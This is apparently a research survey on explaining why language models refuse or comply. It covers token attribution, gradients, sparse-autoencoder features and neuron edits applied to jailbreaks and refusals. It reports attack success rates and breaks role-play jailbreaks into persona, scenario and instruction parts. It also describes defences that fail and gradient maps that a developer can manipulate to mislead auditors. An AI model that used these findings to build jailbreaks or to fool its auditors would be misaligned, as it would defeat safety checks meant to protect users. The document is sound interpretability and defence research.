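The most serious problem is that editing the prompt may change the request. If an analyst deletes "kill" from "How do I kill a person?", the model will probably respond with a clarifying question. Refusal falls to zero, but this shows only that the word was part of a harmful request, not whether the model refused because of the word alone or because of what the whole sentence means. Replacing "kill" with "stop" in "How do I kill a Python process?" is more informative because the request stays the same. Over-refusal is therefore easier to test than justified refusal, as long as someone checks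 that the two prompts mean the same thing.

For jailbreaks, the same problem can make a defence look better than it is. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, introduce ConceptX, which scores content words without gradients. It generates responses to many versions of a prompt, each with a different subset of the content words. A word's score is the difference in the responses' average similarity to a target text, such as the original response, between versions with and without the word. They edited the top-scoring word in 1,113 jailbreak prompts, generated new responses from Mistral-7B and had a safety classifier judge them. The table gives the attack success rates, which started at 46.3% before the edits.

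| How the word was chosen | Word removed | Word replaced with an antonym |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 38.3% | 34.8% |
| TokenSHAP, a similar method that scores every token | 31.2% | 34.3% |
| ConceptX, best version | 24.2% | 30.8% |
| By asking GPT-4o mini | 23.3% | 27.8% |

ConceptX beat random choice by 14 points when the word was removed but by only 4 points when it was replaced, and replacement almost eliminated TokenSHAP's advantage. Amara and colleagues explain that the harmful word is usually a noun such as "drug", which often has no antonym, so their program inserted a random word instead. They think these replacements often preserve the harmful intent, whereas removal disrupts the sentence and its meaning. If so, part of the 14-point advantage comes from turning harmful requests into broken or harmless ones. The classifier's "safe" label doesn't distinguish those cases from refusals.

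The random control also chose among all tokens, while ConceptX chose only among content words, so removing a random content word might have stopped more attacks than removing a random token did. Amara and colleagues include no gradient method in the comparison, so the results don't show whether ConceptX finds better words than a gradient method would. The Self Reminder system prompt, which doesn't identify any words, did slightly better than any of these edits, at 22.3%.

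### Why a gradient can mispredict a word change

A gradient describes the model's behaviour very close to the current embedding, but replacing a word moves the embedding all the way to another word's position. If $e'$ is the replacement's embedding, the linear estimate of the change in the target is

$$F(\text{new}) - F(\text{old}) \approx \nabla_{e_i} F \cdot (e' - e_i) .$$

The estimated effect of replacing "kill" depends on the replacement word, so a single score for "kill" can't predict both the effect of changing it to "stop" and the effect of changing it to "hug". Gradient times input and the gradient norm don't use the replacement word.

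Even with the right replacement in the formula, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a token's embedding is a single number $t$ and the refusal score is $F(t) = t^2$. At the current token, $t = 1$ and the gradient is 2.

| Replacement's embedding | Predicted change in refusal score | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −4 | 0 |
| −2 | −6 | +3 |

An analyst who chose the replacement with the largest predicted drop in the refusal score would raise the score instead. The gradient is correct, but the replacements are too far from the original token for it to predict their effects well.

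Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare gradient-guided token replacements with random ones in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They used ordinary text, four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models, and didn't study refusals. They picked positions in a text at random. At each position, they used the gradient to shortlist the 50 tokens predicted to raise the loss most (the loss is the average negative log-probability of each next token). They tried all 50 and kept the one that raised the loss most, or the original token if none did. As a control, they put a random token in each position where the gradient-guided method had changed the token.

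In the smallest GPT-2 model, with up to 30% of tokens replaced, the average loss rose from 3.92 to 8.52 with random tokens and to 11.03 with gradient-guided ones. The guided replacements did more damage in all six models, at both replacement rates tested. The random replacements are a well-matched control for position and number of edits, but the comparison doesn't isolate the gradient's effect, because the guided program also tried a shortlist of 50 candidates and kept the best. When the shortlist contained only the gradient's top choice, the loss was 8.91, not much higher than with random tokens. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from testing candidates directly, though the runs aren't perfectly matched, since a shortlist of one may lead to fewer accepted edits. Trying 50 random tokens at each position and keeping the best would show how much the gradient adds, but Chan and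 colleagues don't report this control.

The program chose positions at random, so the study also does not show whether gradients can find the important positions, as a token map is meant to do.

### Features upstream of refusal

No published study appears to have tested gradient scores for refusals using matched random edits, new responses and a judge together. Yuan and colleagues came close, but they checked integrated gradients only against annotated words and based their edits on SHAP. The nearest evidence comes from studies that use gradients to choose internal features or weights and then change them.

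Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, took the gradient of the projection on the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B. They measured the projection at layer 15 and the gradient at layer 5. A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many directions that often correspond to recognisable concepts, supplied the candidate features. If $v_k$ is the direction for feature $k$ and $g_i$ is the gradient at token $i$, the feature's score is

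$$\sum_i g_i \cdot v_k .$$

They used the scores only to shortlist features. To test a feature, they added its direction to the activations at every prompt token and generated a new response.

The model normally answered all three test prompts, which asked for a hugging strategy, a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, and a way to get a client to pay for a service. For the laboratory prompt, adding a shortlisted feature for infectious disease made the model refuse and mention a "potentially dangerous pathogen". For the payment prompt, adding a feature for scams made it refuse to help with scamming people. For the hugging prompt, the top-ranked features moved the refusal projection more than randomly chosen ones did.

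This is good evidence that the features found with the gradient can cause refusal. It doesn't show which features normally cause it, because the model wasn't refusing these prompts and the researchers added each feature at about its maximum strength. They chose the prompts by hand to be near the border of refusal, and they suspect the method would work less well on prompts the model already refuses, where the score may be saturated. Because the score is summed over tokens, it also doesn't show which word mattered.

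The wording of the refusals is weaker evidence of why the model refused than it looks. A reader commenting on the post points out that a model may begin to refuse and then write a justification that fits the added feature. In that case, the mention of a pathogen would show only how the model explained the refusal.

### LOCA and the repair of single jailbreaks

LOCA, the method that Kumar and Ahuja introduced in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, works in the opposite direction, from a successful jailbreak back to a refusal. It needs a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. The algorithm has four steps:

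1. Match each token of the jailbreak prompt to a token of the plain request, repeating or skipping tokens when the lengths differ.
2. For every token and every sparse-autoencoder direction, use the gradient to estimate how much copying that component from the plain request would help. The target is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's first-token probabilities are from those for the plain request.
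3. Make the single most promising change.
4. Recompute the gradients and repeat.

If $h_i$ is the jailbreak's activation at token $i$, $h'_i$ the matched activation from the plain request and $v$ a direction, the estimate is

$$\big(\nabla_{h_i} \mathrm{KL} \cdot v\big)\,\big((h'_i - h_i) \cdot v\big) .$$

The second factor is the distance that the activation will move, so the formula estimates the effect of that specific change.

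On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA needed an average of 6 to 8 changes in early layers to make the first token match the original refusal. On the other models, it needed about 9 to 12, often in later layers. An adapted version of the method from Lee, Breck and Arditi usually failed even after 20 changes. In an ablation on Gemma-2-2B, LOCA did worse when it averaged gradients over tokens or when it ranked all the changes at the start instead of recomputing the ranking after each one. The location of a change therefore matters, and a ranking can go out of date after a single edit. A token map computed once can also go out of date if an analyst uses it to edit several words.

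Kumar and Ahuja compared the predicted and actual effects of 28,000 changes on Llama and found an overall correlation of 0.81, with larger errors in layer 3 than from layer 7 onwards. This is encouraging for gradients on internal activations, but predictions for words are probably worse, because token embeddings come even earlier than layer 3 and replacing a word is a much larger change than copying one direction. LOCA had also selected these changes because they were predicted to help, so the correlation may be lower for changes chosen at random.

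The first-token measure can fail. One jailbreak got the model to begin with a refusal and then answer in a second voice. Another asked for a set of writing tasks beginning with the Roman numeral "I", which matches the first word of "I cannot". Among eligible pairs, the refusal and the successful jailbreak response began with the same word in 10.0% of cases for Llama and 5.5% for Gemma-2. Kumar and Ahuja therefore also had a classifier judge complete responses for 50 Llama prompts after 20 changes each. LOCA still had the lowest jailbreak success rate at every layer. This supports the ranking of the methods, but it doesn't confirm that 6 to 8 changes are enough to produce a full refusal. A low success rate also doesn't rule out incoherent responses.

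LOCA worked as well when it matched the jailbreak's tokens to random tokens of the plain request as when it matched them in order. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in a refused request carry a similar safety signal by the time LOCA copies from them. If so, the method finds places where such a signal can restore refusal, which need not be the words that removed it. In one fluent jailbreak, two changes in layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests at a template token, and the other weakened a feature for code generation at a punctuation mark that no reader would have picked out. The comparisons don't include random changes of the same size, so they don't show how many changes an untargeted search would need.

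LOCA's case for explaining each jailbreak separately has some support. Kirch and colleagues (2025), who built the set of 10,800 attempts that LOCA's test prompts come from, trained classifiers on models' internal states to predict which jailbreaks would succeed. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, they report that these classifiers transferred poorly between families of attack. But in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted an activation vector from one class of jailbreaks and found that it also weakened jailbreaks from quite different classes, which suggests a common mechanism. Both findings could be right if different attacks affect early layers differently but have similar effects in later layers.

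### An audit of neurons

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ran one of the best-controlled tests of attribution and refusal, though on neurons rather than tokens. They scored rows of the model's weight matrices, where each row produces one output value of a layer, using a contrastive target based on first tokens. They then set to zero the rows that promoted compliance more on harmful prompts than on similar harmless ones, and measured whether the model refused more.

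They used integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method related to gradient times input. For LRP on Llama-3.1-8B, they also zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer as a strict control. The table gives refusal rates on harmful prompts.

| Topic | Rows chosen by LRP | Random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
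| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The choice of rows clearly matters, but zeroing random rows lowered refusal of the hate prompts below the unedited model's 48.8%. The 54-point gap over this control therefore overstates the gain over the unedited model, which is about 33 points. A token test also needs the unedited prompt as a baseline, since deleting random tokens can change refusal too.

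Integrated gradients also raised refusal on hate and crime to at least 82%, but Eswar and colleagues compared it only with ordinary random selection, not with random rows in the same layers. The evidence that exact positions matter is therefore stronger for LRP. The better method varied by model, so success on one model does not reliably predict success on another.

The edits also had large side effects. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, over-refusal rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%, although it stayed at or below 8% on the harmless prompts matched to the hate and crime sets. Some of the added refusal may therefore reflect a general tendency to refuse. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 22 to 34 points after the hate and crime edits. The medical and legal edits zeroed so many rows that the model could no longer solve the maths problems at all. The refusal classifier is also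 sensitive to stock phrases, and the method selected rows using the same kinds of phrase. Good results on another set of harmful prompts make it unlikely that the model learned only to open its responses differently, but Eswar and colleagues still recommend a judge that is less sensitive to wording.

Two of their findings probably apply to tokens as well. First, the rows that LRP and integrated gradients ranked highest overlapped by only 3% to 6%, yet zeroing either set increased refusal. A successful edit therefore shows that the chosen parts are sufficient to change the behaviour, but other parts may be too. Second, a reproducible map may still be wrong. A method that ranked rows by average activity gave almost the same ranking on different samples of text, but lowered refusal of hate prompts from 48.8% to 12.4%.

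### A comparison with attention biases

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, propose Attention Bias Optimization, which scores tokens by changing how much attention they receive. It adds a number $\alpha_i$ to every attention score for token $i$ and adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i) ,$$

where $y$ is the output token to be explained and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term rewards biases that make the output more likely, and the second penalises large biases. A token that still ends up with a large bias gets a high score.

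They tested this method and others, including two gradient scores, by hiding a password in a long irrelevant text and asking the model for it. A good map should have most of its score on the password sentence, the question and the system prompt. In a separate test, they removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and measured how often the model still answered questions correctly. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on the password test and Qwen3-14B on the document questions.

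| Method | Score on relevant text, 1,000 tokens | Score on relevant text, 4,000 tokens | Accuracy, 50% of tokens removed | Accuracy, 90% removed | Accuracy, 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5% | 1.9% | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 79.3% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 41.8% | 18.8% | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

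Gradient scores barely beat uniform scores in the password test, but that test can understate how well they rank tokens. It measures the share of the total score that falls on relevant text, and in a long text, many small scores on irrelevant tokens add up. If 100 relevant tokens scored 10 each and 9,900 irrelevant ones scored 1 each, only 9% of the total would fall on relevant text, even though every relevant token outranked every irrelevant one. In the removal test, which depends on the ranking, gradient scores did almost as well as the new method until more than half of the text was gone. They did far worse than the new method at finding the most important 5% or 10% of the text, which is closer to what an analyst needs to explain a refusal.

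These tests involve finding facts rather than refusing requests, but another experiment is closer to safety. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the scores to choose which words to blank out in 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. Average toxicity fell from 0.53 to 0.24 with their method and to 0.28 with the best alternative. They left gradient scores out of this comparison and didn't blank out random words, so the experiment doesn't show how much gradient scores or their own scores help.

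### General warnings about gradient maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that don't require knowing the right answer. One replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, and the other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels. A saliency map that explains what the network learned should change a lot in both cases. In their experiments on image classifiers, the plain gradient changed, but a variant called guided backpropagation barely changed when they randomised the weights.

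With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signs of the scores changed almost immediately, but the maps still showed the object's outline because both methods multiply by the input. A viewer could easily have thought the explanation was still valid. Something similar could happen with text if tokens with large-norm embeddings stood out regardless of what the model had learned. An analyst could check a refusal map by recomputing it on a version of the model without safety training. If the same words stood out, the map would be little help in identifying what safety training had changed.

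Later work questions how to interpret these tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the weight test's results depend on the data, and that guided backpropagation passes when the task contains several objects and only one determines the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model, and a score that depends on every weight could still rank the wrong word first.

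A developer can also make gradients misleading on purpose. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a BERT text classifier with a small second network. They trained the second network to have very large gradients at a chosen token while giving nearly equal scores to all answers, so it hardly affected predictions. This is possible because a function can have a steep slope even when its values stay small. For example, $0.01 \sin(1000t)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope can reach 10.

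On film reviews, the merged classifier made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time. But the share of reviews in which the first word had the highest score rose from 8.3% to 99.5% for gradient times input (ignoring signs). For integrated gradients, it rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%, probably because averaging along a path cancels many of the steep ups and downs. It reached 47.8% when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients. These deliberate attacks on small classifiers don't show that ordinary safety training has this effect, but they matter for an outside auditor who has to rely on a developer's weights. Deleting the highlighted words and rerunning the model would expose the manipulation, since those words have almost no effect on the output.

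*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable across equally good models. For example, if "kill" and "how to" usually appear together in refused training prompts, one training run may produce a model that relies on "kill" and another may produce one that relies on "how to". A ranking that is faithful to the first model would then be wrong for the second. The result still allows for a faithful map of a single model, but it is a reason to repeat the test after retraining.

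*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from methods satisfying completeness and a condition called linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model responds when one feature changes. For example, $F_1(t) = t$ and $F_2(t) = 3t - 2t^2$ both equal 0 at the baseline $t = 0$ and 1 at $t = 1$, so integrated gradients gives both a score of 1. But a small increase in $t$ from 1 raises $F_1$ and lowers $F_2$. The plain gradient at $t = 1$ distinguishes them, with values of 1 and −1, although it is reliable only for very small changes.

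The theorem concerns the worst case over a rich class of models, so it doesn't imply that integrated gradients fails on a typical chat model. Eswar and colleagues showed that the method can find useful parts of a network. But the theorem does mean that the scores' mathematical properties alone aren't enough reason to trust them. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets.

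They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on changed inputs. For a 40-token prompt, deleting each token in turn and sampling ten responses to each version, including the original, would take 410 responses. Testing five tokens chosen by gradient against five random ones would take only 110, but this shorter test can easily miss an important token with a low gradient score.

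## When the effect lies in a combination of words

A list of token scores gives each token its own share of the effect. That works if the words act separately, but two phrases may have an effect only together, or either one may be enough alone.

### Two phrases

Let $a$ and $b$ indicate whether each of two phrases in a jailbreak prompt is present (1) or absent (0), and let $F$ be 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses. In the AND case, the model complies only when both phrases are present, so $F = ab$. In the OR case, either phrase is enough, so $F = a + b - ab$. Both formulas also work for values of $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, as if the phrases were partly present, so $F$ has derivatives.

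Integrated gradients with a zero baseline follows the line where both phrases equal $\alpha$. The slope for $a$ is $\alpha$ in the AND case and $1 - \alpha$ in the OR case, and the two have the same average:

$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \int_0^1 (1 - \alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

The same holds for $b$ by symmetry.

| Measurement at $a = b = 1$ | AND case | OR case |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, each phrase | 1 | 0 |
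| Integrated gradients, each phrase | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in $F$ when one phrase is deleted | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in $F$ when both are deleted | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients produces the same map for the AND attack and the OR attack, even though a defender can stop the AND attack by deleting either phrase but has to delete both to stop the OR attack. The completeness check doesn't reveal this difference, because the scores add up to 1 in both cases.

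The plain gradient distinguishes the two cases but misstates the size of the effect in each. In the AND case, the gradients sum to 2, twice the total effect. In the OR case, they are zero, as they would be for two phrases that do nothing. Deleting one phrase at a time also misses the effect in the OR case. For example, if either of two alarming words is enough to cause a refusal, the prompt is still refused when only one is deleted.

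Deleting both phrases separates the OR case from two irrelevant phrases, but it can't separate OR from AND. An analyst therefore needs single and joint deletions, which combine into an interaction score:

$$I_{ab} = F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0) .$$

The score is 1 in the AND case, −1 in the OR case and 0 if the phrases act separately. In this example it also equals the mixed second derivative of $F$, so second derivatives contain the missing information. On a real model, however, they would describe only the effects of very small changes to the embeddings, as first derivatives do.

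### A role-play prompt taken apart

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran joint deletions on fluent jailbreaks. They wrote four role-play prompts and divided the text around the harmful request into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the output. They tested all eight combinations of keeping and deleting these parts on 457 harmful requests. Every version kept the request, so its removal can't explain a drop in compliance.

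The table gives average rates for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The remaining responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

| Parts around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
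| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Added alone, the three parts raise harmful compliance by about 4, 5 and 12 points. Together they raise it by 66 points, about three times the sum of their separate effects. The interaction score is positive for every pair, at 21 to 34 points, so pairs behave somewhat like the AND case. But once two parts are present, the third adds less than the pair scores predict, and the three-way interaction is −37.5 points. The pattern is closer to "any two of the three" than to a pure AND or OR. Converting the rates to log-odds doesn't change the signs, so the 100% limit on rates isn't the only reason the three-way score is negative.

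With the eight rates as the corners of a smooth function, as in the two-phrase example, integrated gradients would assign 15 percentage points of the effect to the persona, 24 to the scenario and 27 to the instructions. These scores add up to the correct total, but adding the instructions' score to the 14% baseline would predict 41% compliance with the instructions alone, when the measured rate was 26%. The scores also don't show that any two parts are enough to push compliance above 50%.

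Combining the persona with the scenario produced almost the same harmful compliance as combining it with the instructions, but refusal was 24% for one combination and 40% for the other. An attribution map that targets refusal could therefore rank the same parts differently from one that targets harmful compliance.

Chowdhury and colleagues found similar dependence inside the models. Just before the response, they shifted the model's internal state towards its average for prompts without the scenario. This reduced harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-8B by 54.5 points when the prompt had no persona, but by only 14.1 points when it had one. In Gemma-2-9B the reductions were nearly equal, at 71.7 and 68.1 points, so how far one part of a prompt can substitute for another depends on the model.

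They wrote the four prompts themselves, with cleanly separated parts, and jailbreaks in circulation may be messier. Automated judges labelled the responses, and people did not check a representative sample of the labels. The rates are averages, so an individual prompt could still be a pure AND or OR case.

### An audit of defences against fluent jailbreaks

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) studies "semantic jailbreaks", which it defines by two conditions. The prompt must be fluent text whose perplexity under a language model is no higher than that of ordinary writing, and it must contain no compact set of tokens whose removal would neutralise it. The second condition excludes the AND case with two short phrases, because deleting either phrase neutralises the prompt.

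The study tested six defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, which gave 13,800 evaluation records. The single-turn tests used 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, and a separate test covered conversations that spread a request over several turns.

Erase-and-Check is the defence most relevant to token attribution. It deletes longer and longer stretches from the end of the prompt, sends each shortened copy to a safety filter, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any copy. This should work against an optimised suffix, because one of the copies will be the plain harmful request. Pratap and colleagues set the maximum deletion to 10%, 30% and 50% of the prompt, or about 40, 118 and 198 tokens. The average attack success rate was 13.16% at all three settings, compared with 13.33% without a defence. They conclude that no single contiguous region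 of the prompt is responsible for the attack.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it deleted only text at the end of each prompt. A short decisive phrase in the first half would have remained in every shortened copy. It also sent the shortened copies to a filter, so the success rate doesn't show whether the target model would have complied with them.

The average is flat despite large changes in individual models. Success fell from 56% to 43% on Granite 4.1 and rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1. A defence that only rejects prompts can't create successful attacks, so the increase must come from differences between runs or from the implementation. With that much variation, identical averages at three depths would be surprising unless the three tests used the same responses. Four of the six models had refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so almost all the evidence comes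 from Granite 4.1 and Phi-4.

Pratap and colleagues also report 91 missed jailbreaks among records where every shortened copy was unsafe. That count is hard to reconcile with the method, because Erase-and-Check should reject a prompt if the filter flags even one copy.

The audit tested no gradient method, so it doesn't show how well token scores work on these prompts. Its definition of "semantic" also builds in part of the conclusion by excluding any fluent jailbreak that fails when someone deletes one short phrase. Pratap and colleagues don't report checking their 100 prompts for such phrases. The results therefore can't establish that fluent jailbreaks in general lack a small set of decisive tokens.

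Their test of Semantic Smoothing, which rewords the prompt before the model answers it, gives somewhat better evidence that exact tokens matter little. With this defence, the attack success rate was 62.5% on Granite 4.1 and 32% on Phi-4, compared with 56% and 24% without a defence. The attacks seem to have still worked after rewording. Hu and colleagues had found the same defence very effective on Vicuna, so the result may depend on the model, the attacks and the type of rewriting. An effect that persists after rewording would fit Token Highlighter's weaker results on PAIR and TAP.

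### How many tokens an optimised prompt needs

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) sampled responses to harmless natural prompts, then used the GCG search to find, for each prompt, a string of tokens that made those responses likely. The strings were mostly unreadable but had roughly the same effect on the model as the original prompts. The researchers had expected the strings to be what optimised prompts look like, a few useful words surrounded by junk.

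Melamed and colleagues then replaced each of the first six tokens in a prompt, one at a time, with a marker for an unknown token. They used KL divergence to measure how far the model's output distribution moved from the original. Replacing a token generally changed the output more for optimised prompts than for natural ones. In the Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2 models, very few tokens in the optimised prompts could be replaced without any effect. They conclude that optimised prompts depend on all of their tokens in a way that natural prompts don't.

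In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used a form of joint deletion. They removed tokens from a prompt one at a time, keeping each deletion only if the model's continuation stayed exactly the same, until they could remove no more. On Pythia-6.9B, they could remove about 20% of the tokens in optimised prompts and 61% of those in natural prompts. Optimised prompts therefore contain some unnecessary tokens, but a much smaller share than natural prompts do.

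The 20% partly reflects the search's fixed length of ten tokens. Rakotonirina and colleagues observed that longer prompts only gained useless tokens, so a jailbreak suffix of 20 or 60 tokens may contain more tokens that an analyst could delete. The natural prompts averaged 39 tokens, which left more room for spare words, although most also lost some of their last ten tokens.

Their replacement test checks whether the output depends on a particular token or only on having some token in that position. After pruning, they tried 10,000 common tokens in each position, and about three quarters of the remaining tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some had hundreds, often unrelated in meaning. Deleting one of these filler tokens changes the output even though its content hardly matters. The unknown-token marker that Melamed and colleagues used may also have made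 some tokens look more important than they were, since it is only one possible replacement and an unusual one.

Neither study used jailbreaks or measured refusal. If the same pattern holds for jailbreaks, deleting a single token should reveal more about an optimised suffix, where many tokens are individually necessary, than about a fluent jailbreak, where the remaining words can often produce the same effect.

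### Scoring phrases instead of tokens

Larger units help when the words that work together are next to each other. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, although the praise comes from the combination. Scoring "never fails" as one unit avoids this.

The sum of a phrase's token scores can differ from the effect of deleting the phrase. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the two halves of a phrase. Deleting the phrase lowers $F$ by 1 in both the AND and the OR case. The integrated-gradients scores correctly sum to 1 in both cases, but the plain gradients sum to 2 in the AND case and 0 in the OR case. Summing gradients therefore doesn't recover an effect that the individual gradients missed. Integrated gradients gets the total right here only because the phrase is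 the whole input. If the phrase interacts with words elsewhere in the prompt, its score will include an arbitrary share of that joint effect.

Grouping adjacent words also can't capture a persona at the start of a prompt that works together with an instruction at the end. Longer units lose detail. If one sentence contains both the harmful request and part of the role-play, its score can't show which of them influenced the model.

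### Deleting several phrases together

Joint deletion can find combinations of words that are far apart, but the number of prompt versions grows quickly. Three parts have eight versions, which require 80 responses at ten samples each. Ten phrases have 1,024 versions and require 10,240 responses. Testing only single phrases and pairs reduces this to 56 versions and 560 responses, but would miss three-way effects like the one in the role-play experiment. For 40 tokens, even singles and pairs require more than 8,000 responses.

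The SPEX algorithm reduces the number of runs by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which sets of words to mask, so that it can identify the important combinations from a limited number of results. It then fits a simple function to the model's outputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 words, and introduces a version that needs about a tenth as many. This version fits decision trees to the masked results and relies on the researchers' observation that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too.

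In one SPEX example, GPT-4o mini got a modified trolley problem wrong 92% of the time, although the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. Single-word scores attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an effect from the combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. Kang and colleagues don't report changing those four words to test this explanation.

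Both algorithms predicted the effects of masking better than single-word scores did. The tests covered film reviews, question answering and image captions, but not refusals. For generated answers, the algorithms measured only the probability of the original response, which can fall when only the wording of the answer changes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms may still need too many runs for many uses, and that interpreting the combinations by hand is slow.

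Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects. The score $I_{ab}$ combines four rates, so with ten responses per version and rates near one half, its standard error is about 0.32, too large to detect anything but a very strong interaction. With 100 responses per version, it falls to 0.10. For a set $S$ of several phrases, the general formula is

$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, F(T) ,$$

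where $F(T)$ is the output when only the phrases in $T$ are present. Each extra phrase doubles the number of terms, and the noise grows with them.

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this formula on multiple-choice questions and made trivial changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the large interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model gave the same answer. They attribute this to instability in the model, but some of it may come from the measure. Kang and colleagues warn that interactions of this kind amplify small variations in the output. Either way, an analyst who finds a combination in one jailbreak should repeat the test on paraphrases before treating it as an explanation of the attack.

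A compromise that takes less compute is to shortlist about five phrases and test all 32 combinations of them. Integrated gradients is better than the plain gradient for making the shortlist. In the OR case, it gives both phrases a score of one half, while the plain gradient gives both zero, which would leave them out of the test.
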